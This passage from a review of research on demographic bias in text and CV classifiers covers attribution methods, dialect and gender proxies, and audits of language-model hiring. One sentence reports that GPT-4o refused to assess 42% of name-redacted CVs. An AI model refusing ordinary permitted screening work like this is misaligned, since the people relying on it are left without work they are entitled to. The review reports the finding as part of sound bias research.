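*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls it contested whether attention weights explain a model's output, but the case for reading raw weights as importance scores remains weak. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats the objection that very different weights can give nearly the same output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that looking at a model's attention without intervening cannot establish what the model uses. Others have tried to make attention weights better explanations. Bibal and colleagues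 review training methods that tie each recurrent state more closely to its own word, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) derives a transformed version of the weights that removes the ambiguity.

Transformers add a further difficulty because they have many sets of attention weights. The standard BERT has 144, from 12 attention "heads" in each of 12 layers. For "You are a smart woman", Attanasio and colleagues found different patterns in different layers and heads, and could not infer the classifier's bias towards "woman" from them. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to find which input words matter, since other methods exist for that purpose. This objection seems right for bias audits, because attention can suggest words to test, but another method is needed to test them.

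### Language models as classifiers

A language model that classifies from a written instruction gives its label as text, so the researcher has to choose a numeric score f. A natural choice is the log-probability of answering "toxic" minus that of "harmless". The instruction should stay fixed, so that only the words of the classified text change.

If the model is available only through a company's interface, a researcher cannot compute gradients. Occlusion, LIME and sampled Shapley values still work if the interface returns probabilities. If it returns only labels, the researcher has to count how often the label changes over repeated runs. Occluding every word of a 200-word post takes 201 predictions. Testing a short list of suspected markers, first one at a time and then together, takes far fewer.

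Models with downloadable weights allow more. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies gradient times input, a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values, LIME and occlusion to six of them. Relevance propagation is another option. It starts from the output score and shares it backwards through the network, layer by layer. In its basic form, unit j receives

R(j) = Σₖ [z(j,k) / Σᵢ z(i,k)] R(k)

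where z(j,k) is the amount that unit j contributed to unit k in the next layer. The total stays the same at every layer, and the shares that reach the input are the attributions. This costs roughly as much as a gradient. Attention rollout, which multiplies together the matrices (A + I)/2 from all the layers, where A is a layer's attention weights and I is the identity matrix, lacks this property and leaves out the rest of the network.

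Relevance propagation once needed custom code for each model design, but the software in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) handled 31,464 of 31,465 operations in 15 models, including a small Llama, without it. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tested relevance propagation on wrong answers from current language models by masking the top-ranked tokens until the answer changed. One version succeeded in every case and needed to mask 2.0 tokens on average, while plain gradients needed 3.7 and succeeded in 96.7% of cases. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that its method was more faithful than gradient-based and attention-based ones on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including on film reviews. Developers usually test their own method against older ones, so the ranking of the newest methods is uncertain. Relevance propagation still looks like a better default than plain gradients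 for these models, with occlusion as a check on any word that matters to the conclusion.

Models that write out their reasoning before giving a label are harder to audit. Gradient and propagation methods normally treat the written reasoning as fixed, so a dialect spelling could lead the model to describe the author as aggressive, and that description could lead to the label, while the spelling scores close to zero. To catch this, a researcher has to change the spelling and let the model write its reasoning again, several times for each version, because the reasoning varies from run to run.

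## Training experiments with convolutional and recurrent classifiers

According to the marker-word arithmetic, a classifier will treat dialect as evidence about the label whenever the training labels are unevenly spread across groups. Liu and colleagues tested this by building the imbalance into their training data. They trained a convolutional and a recurrent network on five tasks from three collections of tweets. Each tweet's group is that of its writer.

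### The tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) prepared two of the collections, DIAL and PAN16, for *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. DIAL was selected from 59.2 million tweets for which software had estimated the author's race from location and wording. Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets where the software was more than 80% confident. They used African American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for Black and white authors, so a "race" gap on DIAL is strictly a gap between two ways of writing. They call DIAL an extreme case because the labels depend partly on the words. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) still use DIAL as a benchmark in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, but point out that its race labels are not self-reported.

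DIAL has two tasks, both with automatic labels. For sentiment, Elazar and Goldberg collected tweets with happy or sad emojis, used the emoji as the label and deleted it from the text. For mention detection, they labeled each tweet by whether it mentioned another user and deleted the user's name. No annotator read the tweets, so annotators' prejudices can't explain a disparity on these tasks, though differences in how the groups use emojis could.

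PAN16 contains up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 people. Annotators used each person's online profiles to label their gender and age. The task for PAN16 is also mention detection.

The third collection is the English part of the Multilingual Twitter Corpus, which Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*. They merged existing hate speech datasets and used software to estimate each user's race from the profile photo. They avoided estimating race from the tweets because differences between the resulting groups could then come from the wording used to define them. For 50 English-language users, the software's estimate of race matched the majority judgment of three annotators 90% of the time.

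### Four positive texts for every negative one

Liu and colleagues made each training set half positive and half negative, with half of the texts from each group, but Group I had four positive texts for every negative one and Group II had the reverse. Depending on the task, Group I consists of white authors, men or people aged 18 to 34, and "positive" means happy, mentioning someone, or hateful.

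The convolutional network (CNN) had the same number and sizes of filters as Kim's, and the recurrent network (RNN) had a single layer of gated recurrent units. Both started from random embeddings, so associations in pretrained word vectors can't have affected the results. In the table, error rates are percentages and DPDs are in percentage points. The last column shows the CNN's DPD after Liu and colleagues added texts until each group had as many positive as negative examples.

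| Task and group | CNN false positives, I / II | CNN false negatives, I / II | DPD, CNN | DPD, RNN | DPD, CNN, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race (DIAL) | 47.0 / 23.4 | 21.3 / 62.8 | 32.5 | 34.6 | 12.4 |
| Mention, race (DIAL) | 48.7 / 16.0 | 17.3 / 34.9 | 25.2 | 24.0 | 3.0 |
| Mention, gender (PAN16) | 23.9 / 12.3 | 13.1 / 23.0 | 10.8 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| Mention, age (PAN16) | 24.9 / 9.9 | 16.5 / 26.4 | 12.5 | 10.2 | 1.1 |
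| Hate speech, race (Multilingual) | 80.3 / 1.8 | 12.1 / 49.4 | 57.9 | 55.0 | 57.5 |

In every row, the group with more positive training examples has more false positives and fewer false negatives. The CNN missed 62.8% of the happy tweets by Black authors, while random guessing would miss about 50%.

Differences in the groups' true labels can't account for these DPDs. The reported rates are consistent only if half of each group's test tweets were positive. For white authors on the sentiment task, for example, the true positive rate (78.7%) and the false positive rate (47.0%) average 62.8%, the rate of positive predictions that Liu and colleagues report. With equal label shares, a classifier with the same error rates for both groups would have a DPD of zero.

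The two architectures differ by less than three points in every row. This suggests that the size of the disparity depends mainly on the data, and that replacing one network with the other wouldn't help. The evidence is weaker for longer documents, because the tweets average only 11 to 20 words, which gives a recurrent network little chance to use distant context. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so the small differences may be noise.

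Balancing the data almost eliminated the disparity in the three mention tasks, which is good evidence that the imbalance caused it. On sentiment, the DPD was still 12.4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of the added tweets had no features typical of their author's group and so did nothing to correct the imbalance. Emojis may also be a less reliable guide to sentiment in one of the dialects. With balanced data, false positive rates still differed by 21.0 points but false negative rates by only 3.9, so the classifier was less accurate for one group.

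### Why sentiment accuracy was so low

The CNN labelled only 61.4% of the sentiment test tweets correctly, and the RNN 61.2%, when guessing would give 50%. The labels are part of the problem. Elazar and Goldberg's own network reached only 67.4% on balanced data, and they found that many of the tweets it got wrong were ambiguous, such as "You make me so angry, yet you make me so happy."

The rest of the loss is probably due to the shortcut. Liu and colleagues' CNN improved to 67.6% when they trained it on balanced data, although that training set was also larger. In contrast, imbalance raised the accuracy of Elazar and Goldberg's network from 67.4% to 79.5%, probably because their evaluation data had the same imbalance as their training data, so recognising the dialect helped.

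A difficult task also gives weak cues more influence. If the emotional words in most tweets leave the odds close to even, a dialect spelling that shifts the odds slightly is enough to change many labels. The same 4:1 ratio would probably produce a smaller gap on a task with clearer evidence.

The other factor is how recognisable the groups are. If the best possible classifier can tell two equally large groups apart with accuracy a, no classifier's DPD can exceed 2a − 1, because its output could otherwise be used to guess the group with accuracy above a. Elazar and Goldberg's networks identified race from DIAL tweets with 83.9% accuracy, and gender and age from PAN16 tweets with 67.7% and 64.8%. Taking these as estimates of a gives limits of about 68, 35 and 30 points. The CNN's DPDs were between 30% and 48% of these limits, so much of the difference between DIAL and PAN16 may come from how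 easy the groups are to recognise. DIAL's groups are unusually easy to recognise because its tweets were selected for being strongly dialectal.

### The hate speech result is suspicious

The hate speech row doesn't fit this explanation. Guessing that every tweet the CNN flagged came from a white author and every other tweet from a nonwhite author would be right 79% of the time, averaged over the two groups, and 89% of the time among harmless tweets alone. That accuracy seems far too high for 20-word tweets whose race labels contain errors. Balancing the training data also made practically no difference.

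Huang and colleagues trained a similar CNN on the same corpus without adding any imbalance. Its false positive rates for white and nonwhite authors differed by only 2.9 points, and its false negative rates by 0.7. They add up each group's distance from the overall rate, but with only two groups this equals the plain difference. (BERT's gaps were smaller still, but with an AUC of 0.581 it could barely detect hate speech at all.)

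One possible explanation for the 58-point gap is that the two groups' harmless tweets in Liu and colleagues' sample came largely from different source datasets. The words that best predicted race in Huang and colleagues' analysis included "gg", "wadhwa" and "freebsd", which look like vocabulary from particular online arguments rather than a dialect. A classifier could learn which dataset a tweet came from and appear to have learned its author's race. Until someone checks this, the gap shouldn't count as an estimate of the effect of writing style.

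The corpus also contradicts Liu and colleagues' premise that the texts contain no explicit demographic information. "Feminists" and a racial slur were among the most predictive words, and hate speech often names its targets. Part of any disparity on this corpus may therefore be bias towards groups that the text names. The other collections may also contain protected terms, since nobody reports removing them. PAN16 tweets could well include phrases such as "as a mother".

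### The same imbalance with other models

*Null It Out* (2020) repeated the sentiment experiment with DeepMoji, a network pretrained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis, but with the imbalance reversed: African American English made up most of the happy tweets and Standard American English most of the sad ones. As those shares rose from 50% to 60%, 70% and 80%, the TPR gap grew from 0.19 to 0.29, 0.38 and 0.45, while overall accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.84. The effect therefore doesn't depend on which dialect gets the positive labels. There was already a gap at 50%, so balanced labels don't guarantee equal treatment.

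In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) varied the imbalance in the same way with DeepMoji, but their aim was to study how to remove information about race from its vectors. This removal reduced sentiment accuracy more when the data was more imbalanced. They also tested sentiment classifiers built on the frozen vectors of BERT and of the language model DeepSeek-LLM-7B. At any given level of disparity, the DeepSeek classifier was more accurate, which suggests that its vectors separate sentiment from dialect better. But they varied the imbalance only with DeepMoji, so their work doesn't show how much a 4:1 ratio would affect a newer model.

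Language models that classify from an instruction have no labelled training set to balance. According to *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), models from nine organisations nevertheless all classified texts in African American English less favourably. In the training experiments, the researchers could set the direction of the disparity by choosing which group got the positive labels. The nine organisations' models all share the same direction, which points to a different cause, presumably associations from pretraining or later training that the models have in common.

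### Group information that classifiers absorb unasked

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether a classifier picks up the group of a tweet's author even when group and label are unrelated in the training data. They trained an LSTM to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, on data balanced for both label and group. They then froze the LSTM and trained a second network, the "attacker", to predict the author's group from the vector the LSTM produced for each tweet. They counted any attacker accuracy above 50% on new tweets as leakage.

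The attacker identified race with 64.5% accuracy from the sentiment network's vectors and 71.5% from the mention network's. Its accuracy was 60.1% for gender and 59.4% for age. When the LSTM's training data had an 80:20 imbalance, leakage of race from the sentiment network rose to 73.5%, while leakage of age hardly changed, at 59.7%.

The information may be available without affecting the label, as in the balanced marker-word example. Leakage is therefore a reason to look for a disparity, but it can't replace measuring one.

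Some of the tweets that attackers consistently recognised had distinctive spellings, such as "Naw im cool", and others had revealing topics, such as "I want to be tan again" and complaints about Spanish homework. Elazar and Goldberg also trained a version of the network to hide race, then swapped parts between it and the original. The original's recurrent layer with the other network's embeddings leaked race at 67.8%, while the reverse combination leaked it at 59.3%. Most of the information was therefore in how the network combined words, so a list of suspicious words would miss much of it.

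The network trained to hide race also shows that a failure to predict race from its vectors can be misleading. At the end of training, the opposing network predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, no better than chance. A new network with the same architecture as the opposing one then reached 56.0% on the same vectors, and a network tested on new tweets reached 59.7%.

Leakage can also be specific to one sample. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the gender and age experiments. Using a network that hadn't been trained to hide either attribute, their attackers identified gender with 56.8% accuracy and age with 67.9% on held-out PAN16 tweets. On two other collections of tweets, accuracy for gender fell to 50.9% and 51.6%. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts, accuracy didn't exceed about 51%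 for either gender or age. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had learned patterns specific to the PAN16 sample.

They didn't retest race, where leakage was stronger and the vocabulary more obviously dialectal. But their result casts doubt on what Liu and colleagues' PAN16 gaps mean. With about 400 tweets per author, a classifier can learn the habits of 436 individuals. The gaps of 10 to 12 points are real for this sample but may not appear in other samples of men and women, or of younger and older people.

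### Do the label and the group depend on the same words?

Liu and colleagues suspected that their classifiers were using words that also identify the author's group, and designed a test with four steps:

1. Train one CNN to predict the label and another with the same architecture to predict the author's group.
2. Fit a separate explainer, based on L2X, to each CNN. For a text of n words, the explainer produces n weights that sum to one.
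3. For each text, measure how far the label weights P differ from the group weights Q.
4. Average this difference over the texts, and repeat the procedure with different degrees of imbalance in the training data.

The measure in the third step is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(i) log[P(i)/M(i)] + ½ Σ Q(i) log[Q(i)/M(i)]

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two explainers' word weights is zero if the weights are identical. With base-2 logarithms, it reaches its maximum of 1 if no word gets weight from both explainers. For a two-word text with weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), it is about 0.28.

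When the training data for the DIAL and PAN16 tasks was balanced, the divergence was high and the DPD was low. As the imbalance grew, the divergence fell and the DPD rose. Liu and colleagues concluded that imbalance leads classifiers to predict the label from language associated with the author's group.

Imbalance also changes which words predict the group. At a ratio of 4:1, 80% of happy training tweets come from Group I. Suppose "love" appears in 20% of happy tweets and 5% of sad ones in both groups. With balanced data, the word doesn't help predict the author's group. With the 4:1 and 1:4 ratios, it appears in 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 17% of Group I's tweets and 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 8% of Group II's. The group model can therefore use "love" to predict the group, and its weights move towards those of the label model even if the label model ignores dialect.

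If all of Group I's texts were positive and all of Group II's negative, the label model and the group model would have the same task. Their explainers should then agree, whether the models used dialect, emotional words or both. Because the Jensen-Shannon divergence treats P and Q alike, it can't distinguish a label model that has started to use dialect from a group model that has started to use sentiment.

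Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their attackers on balanced data, even when the main network's data was imbalanced, because otherwise an attacker could do well just by predicting sentiment. Liu and colleagues used Elazar and Goldberg's datasets and describe varying the balance of "the training data", but they don't say whether the group model had its own balanced set. They also don't report the group model's accuracy. If it had been trained on 4:1 data, a score close to 50% on balanced data would have shown that it was mostly using the label.

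The disparities still support their conclusion. On test data with equal label shares, a classifier could not have a DPD of 32.5 points if it used only features that are equally common in both groups' happy tweets and equally common in both groups' sad ones, so it must have used something linked to identity. The saliency test was meant to show also that the same words drive both predictions, but that remains unproven.

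### Can the explainers be trusted?

The weights themselves are also questionable. *Learning to Explain* reports good results for the original L2X on artificial data, where the important features were known. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) warn in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training can let a selector encode the prediction. Liu and colleagues avoid the most obvious version of this problem because they train their explainer against the original classifier with its parameters fixed, so the classifier can't learn to decode the selector's choices.

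The explainer can still mislead in another way. It is a recurrent network that reads the whole text, and its training rewards weights that lead the classifier to the right output. If "terrible" and "goin" would each be enough for a negative prediction, the explainer can give nearly all the weight to either one, as with the two redundant markers.

This procedure also gives the classifier inputs unlike those it was trained on. Liu and colleagues multiply each word's embedding by its weight, so equal weights in an 11-word tweet would shrink every embedding to an eleventh of its normal size. Putting most of the weight on one word keeps that word's embedding near its normal size, which may favour concentrated explanations even when the prediction depended on many words.

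A better version of the test would train one group model on balanced data and keep it fixed while the label model's training data becomes more imbalanced. If the divergence still fell, the cause would have to be the label model or its explainer. Researchers could then replace the suspected markers in the test tweets ("goin" with "going", for example) and see how much of the DPD disappears. This would measure reliance on those markers directly, without an explainer.

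## Gender gaps in biographies and CVs after gendered words are removed

Liu and colleagues had to create their 4:1 imbalances, but occupations are already imbalanced by gender. If most nurses are women and most surgeons are men, any word that is more common in women's biographies becomes evidence for "nurse", just as "yup" became evidence for a negative label. A classifier that learns this will tend to miss female surgeons more often than male ones, and male nurses more often than female ones.

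De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for this pattern in Bias in Bios, their dataset of 397,340 English biographies from the web. It covers 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They searched for lines that began with a name and a job title, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They used the title as the label and deleted that sentence, so the classifier had to predict the occupation from the rest of the biography. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, so the data include only people described as "he" or "she".

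They compared three classifiers. A bag-of-words model records which words a biography contains, ignoring their order, and gives each word a weight for each occupation. A simple embedding model averages the words' pretrained vectors and weights the numbers in that average. The most complex is the recurrent network with attention described earlier. They trained each classifier on the full texts and again on texts without first names, gendered pronouns and titles.

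### Gaps that follow the share of women in a job

De-Arteaga and colleagues correlated the TPR gap for women in each occupation with women's share of that occupation.

| | Bag of words | Averaged embeddings | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of gap with women's share, full text | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Correlation of gap with women's share, scrubbed text | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Predictions that change in a counterfactual swap, full text | 5.5% | 12.2% | 4.6% |
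| Accuracy at predicting gender from scrubbed text | 65.5% | not reported | 68.2% |

A positive correlation means a classifier does relatively better on women in jobs where women are common. Removing gendered words weakened the correlation only a little, and overall accuracy stayed roughly the same.

These correlations don't depend on the size of the gaps. If scrubbing halved the gap in every occupation, the correlation would stay the same. The small drops in correlation in the table are therefore not evidence that scrubbing achieved little. Scrubbing did shrink the gaps, although some remained very large. The correlations show that the remaining gaps still tend to disadvantage whichever gender is the minority in an occupation.

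De-Arteaga and colleagues made the counterfactual swap by removing first names and exchanging the other gendered words, such as "she" for "he". The bag-of-words classifier recognised some female rappers as rappers only after the swap. It had originally labelled 14.7% of these women as models.

To find out how much gender information remains after scrubbing, they trained further classifiers to predict gender from scrubbed biographies. They used 21 occupations with equal numbers of men and women in each, so that recognising the occupation wouldn't help. The classifiers were 65.5% to 68.2% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, so the scrubbed text still contains information about gender, even among people in the same occupation.

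### How a gap compounds an imbalance

Before scrubbing, the bag-of-words model recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Out of 1,000 surgeons, then, 146 are women and 854 are men, and the classifier finds about 80 of the women and 606 of the men. Women's share of the surgeons found is

0.146 × 0.545 / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 11.6%.

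De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that a classifier worsens the gender imbalance in an occupation whenever the minority gender has the lower true positive rate (TPR). Among the people it correctly identifies, the ratio of women to men is the original ratio multiplied by women's TPR divided by men's. For surgeons, that multiplier is 0.545/0.71, or about 0.77. Scrubbing reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, since the TPR gaps on scrubbed text still correlate with the share of women in each occupation.

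If the surgeons the classifier found in one round became the whole pool for the next, the factor of 0.77 would apply again each time, and women would make up about 4% of the pool after five rounds. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds with the recurrent network's results, letting the gap change with women's share. The simulation is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its speed, because people also enter professions by routes that involve no classifier, and a recruiter would also contact people wrongly labelled as surgeons.

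### Attention to the word "women"

To find out which words the recurrent network was using in place of pronouns, De-Arteaga and colleagues turned to its attention weights:

1. They trained a network of the same design to predict gender from scrubbed biographies.
2. They added up the attention that each word received across the test biographies. The words with the highest totals were consistently "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female".
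3. They looked up the attention that these words received in the two occupation networks, one trained on full text and the other on scrubbed text.

The network trained on scrubbed text put more attention on "women" in every occupation than the network trained on the original text. Its attention to the other words also increased, though less for "husband". The researchers took this to suggest that the network used such words as proxies for gender once the pronouns were gone.

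They also warned that a classifier can use information about gender without producing a TPR gap, since "women" received attention even in occupations with little or no gap. The classifier may, for example, use this information to distinguish two similar jobs with different shares of women, such as physician and surgeon.

The five words are a bigger problem for citing the analysis as evidence of subtle proxies. "Women", "woman" and "female" are protected terms. "Mother" directly marks the gender of a person it describes, and mentioning someone's "husband" usually reveals theirs. The scrub list missed all five words, so the analysis is good evidence that the list was too short, but little evidence of whether a classifier picks up on tone, style or choice of topic. Some of the 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy at predicting gender must also come from these words.

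Part of the increase in attention could be automatic, because the weights in each biography add up to one and removing "she" and "her" leaves more for the remaining words. A neutral word such as "university" might also have gained attention, but De-Arteaga and colleagues report no such comparison. "Women" can also describe the work itself, as in a physician's biography that mentions women's health. Attention weights are also unreliable guides to what a network uses. Deleting the five words, retraining the network and measuring the gaps again would have been a more direct test.

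In another experiment, they gave both occupation networks biographies that still contained "she". The network trained without that word assigned much more attention to it than the network trained with it. They attribute this to the pretrained embeddings, which place "she" close to words that were in the network's training data. Anyone who scrubs the training data should therefore also scrub the texts to be classified.

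Adding up attention also favours common words, so it could easily have missed rarer proxies. Jeyaraj and Delany (2025), in *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, got a very different list of words from a BERT classifier that detects gender stereotypes. They set a threshold score for each of four attribution methods, including attention, and more than 95% of the words above it were not explicitly gendered. Their result doesn't show which words an occupation classifier uses, though, because detecting stereotypes is a different task from recognising occupations.

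### Different work or different descriptions?

A gap that remains after every gendered word is removed may still have little to do with how men and women write. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of heart surgeons and 40% of cosmetic surgeons, regardless of gender. If 20% of the male surgeons and 50% of the female surgeons do cosmetic work, the true positive rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72% for men and 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% for women. The 12-point gap comes entirely from specialism. The same gap could arise if men and women performed the same operations but women's biographies used fewer of the words that the classifier associates with surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention both explanations but do not decide between them.

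The classifier misses more women whether or not specialism causes the gap, so specialism doesn't excuse it. But the cause does affect the remedy, because more training examples of cosmetic surgeons would help with a gap due to specialism, while rewording biographies would not.

In *Professional Presentation and Projected Power*, Yang, Njoto and colleagues (2022) collected CVs from 1,789 Americans in full-time work across 16 occupations. Participants stated their gender and submitted a CV as if applying for their next promotion. They were asked to copy from their existing CVs. After allowing for occupation and length, the researchers found that women used more verbs that imply little power over the thing or person acted on, such as "assist", "learn" and "serve".

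The use of "assist" may reflect junior jobs rather than a difference in how men and women describe themselves, since women in the sample tended to hold lower-ranking positions. The 16 occupational groups were also broad. Among people working in education, the words typical of men's CVs included "technology" and "lead", and those typical of women's included "child" and "elementary". These words may reflect different jobs within education, because a primary school teacher and an IT coordinator would write different CVs whatever their gender.

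Yang and colleagues also predicted gender after balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation. A fine-tuned transformer had an F1 score of 0.71 on the full text and 0.66 after they removed pronouns and every named person, place and organisation. Random guessing scored 0.48. The remaining signal could come from job level, specialism or style, but the experiment can't separate their contributions.

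*PopResume* (2026) tries to separate such influences using artificial CVs based on US population statistics. The CVs are designed to distinguish a protected attribute's effect on a score through job-related qualifications from its effect through demographic proxies. Someone still has to decide which category each feature belongs to. A specialism, for example, could count as a qualification or as a result of earlier discrimination.

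### CVs from eight technology firms

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, had enough data to control for much of the difference in people's work. From 709,000 CVs sent to eight American IT firms, they paired men with women who had the same type of degree and field of study, a similar amount of experience, and similar skills and job titles. This left 348,000 CVs. They then removed more and more of the text and measured how well a classifier could still tell the women's CVs from the men's, using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

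| Removed from the CVs | Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word weights | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word weights | 0.78 |
| The above and a list of gendered words | Word weights | 0.75 |
| The above and hobbies | Word weights | 0.75 |
| The same as in the row above | BigBird | 0.82 |
| The above and the 1,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.78 |
| The above and the 10,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.72 |
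| The above and the 40,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.54 |

Without the pairing, the first figure was 0.88, so differences in skills and experience explain only a little of how predictable gender is. BigBird, a transformer for long documents, predicted gender from the scrubbed text more accurately than the simple classifier did. A scrub list that looks adequate when tested with a simple model may therefore fail with a stronger one.

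The list of gendered words was longer than the one for Bias in Bios and included "women", "female", "mother" and "sorority". But it missed "his", "mom", "brother", "lady" and "actress", which were all among the words that BigBird relied on most, as ranked by a version of Shapley values. Other top words referred to single-gender institutions. "Eagle" and "scout" indicated men, and "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, indicated women. Few of the top words seem to reflect tone, though "collaboratively" and "diligently" were among the adverbs typical of women.

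Deleting words probably achieves less than the last three rows of the table suggest. Parasurama and Sedoc removed the words only from the test CVs and didn't retrain BigBird, which had learned to depend on them. A newly trained model could have used the remaining text, just as Elazar and Goldberg's new networks predicted race from vectors on which the original adversary had failed.

Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a model to predict which applicants the firms had called back. As they removed gender information from the CVs, the model's performance held up until the gender classifier's AUC had fallen to about 0.7. By the time gender was almost unpredictable, the callback model was useless. They didn't compare its predictions for men and women, so their work shows how much gender information CVs contain and how much removing it worsens callback predictions, but not whether removing it makes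 screening fairer.

Parasurama and Sedoc (2022) stress in *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring* that many of the predictive words don't fit stereotypes of masculine and feminine language. For example, "married" predicted that a CV belonged to a man. In an interview for Goizueta Business School's *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes?*, Parasurama said that mentions of parenthood did too, and explained that employers tend to reward fathers and penalise mothers. The pattern can reverse when other people do the writing. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) cites a study of feedback on medical students in which words about family and children were more common in assessments of women. A list of proxies for CVs may therefore be wrong for reference letters.

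### Names and language models

Language models show gender gaps even when they classify biographies without training on labelled examples. On a small version of Bias in Bios, *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports an overall TPR gap of 6.05 percentage points for Llama 3.1, but the root mean square of the gaps in individual occupations was 28.50 points. Large gaps in opposite directions evidently cancel out in the overall figure, although chance variation in a small sample also increases the root mean square.

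An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, isolated the effect of names by inserting each of 470 first names into the same scrubbed biographies, 270 per occupation, and asking four small language models for the person's job. With Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between how female a name is and the true positive rate (TPR) was −0.55 for pastors and 0.68 for dietitians. One dietitian's biography produced "personal trainer" with the names Duc, Hunter and Dakota, and "dietitian" with Ivory, Laquinta and Bonnie. After scrubbing, that biography still mentioned pregnancy and "becoming a new mom", so a name can change a prediction even when the rest of the text reveals the person's gender.

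With CVs, the direction of the bias varies between studies. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five language models 60 CVs in a Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore gender did not significantly change this gap, but replacing the name with a placeholder removed almost all of it.

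That last result follows from the experiment's design. The two versions of each CV differed only in the name, so removing the name made them identical. The experiment contains no proxies, so it can't show whether scrubbing works when they are present. Scrubbing also had an unexpected drawback, as GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the CVs with the placeholder.

Small tests can also miss effects that appear in realistic conditions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions to accept only the best candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, and anti-bias instructions that had worked in simpler tests no longer worked.

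*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) describes an audit of a CV sorter, now in use, in which names had very little influence on scores. The sorter redacts personal details before scoring. The auditors rescored 300 CVs with names that suggested different genders and ethnic backgrounds, and scores moved by about 0.6 points out of 100 on average, close to the effect of changing the phone number. Masking affiliations, which the sorter deliberately leaves in, moved scores about twice as much. The effect of affiliations would probably be larger for real applicants, because the institutions in these CVs were invented and had no prestige. The redaction step had missed any name with a middle initial, and after the auditors fixed this fault it removed 96.6% of surnames.

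### Language models and CVs without names

Tan, Khoo and colleagues' *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used CVs without names. The researchers wrote 100 CVs for real job advertisements in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, which differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They chose these details to suggest one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. For example, a man's CV might list building custom PCs as a hobby, and a woman's might list baking pastries.

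Language models identified the intended gender with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.98. With Gemini 3 Flash, the score was 0.47 when the CV listed only languages, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Several weak clues thus combined into a nearly certain one. (Hobbies made no difference to the simple classifier for the IT firms' CVs, perhaps because real applicants' hobbies are less stereotyped.)

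Tan and colleagues then had 18 language models score every CV and recorded how often each group achieved the top score for a job. Versions implying a male candidate ranked above those implying a female one in all four ethnic groups, by about one place out of eight on average. When the models compared each version with a CV that lacked the extra details, men did better than women among Chinese and Caucasian candidates but worse among Indian and Malay candidates. Ethnicity mattered more than gender in both tests. The gap between the best- and worst-placed of the eight groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points.

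A model might mark down pastry-baking because it treats the hobby as a sign that the candidate is a woman, or because it rates building computers as more useful at work. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the order of the groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations, so usefulness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In both cases, the hobby is a proxy and the outcome for the applicant is the same.

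Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) compared names and wording directly in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They took 2,484 CVs with names removed and made male and female versions of each, with the same work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive phrases. For example, the woman might be an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and the man a "technical" one and a "technical lead". Five language models, each prompted to act as two types of recruiter, estimated a suitable salary. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and recruiter, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

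They then crossed the two kinds of cue in 300 of the CVs, pairing some male names with female-coded phrases and some female names with male-coded ones. The table shows how much the salary estimate rose when each kind of cue was switched from female to male and the other stayed fixed. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Name and pronouns, ordinary recruiter | Phrases, ordinary recruiter | Name and pronouns, senior expert | Phrases, senior expert |
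|---|---|---|---|---|
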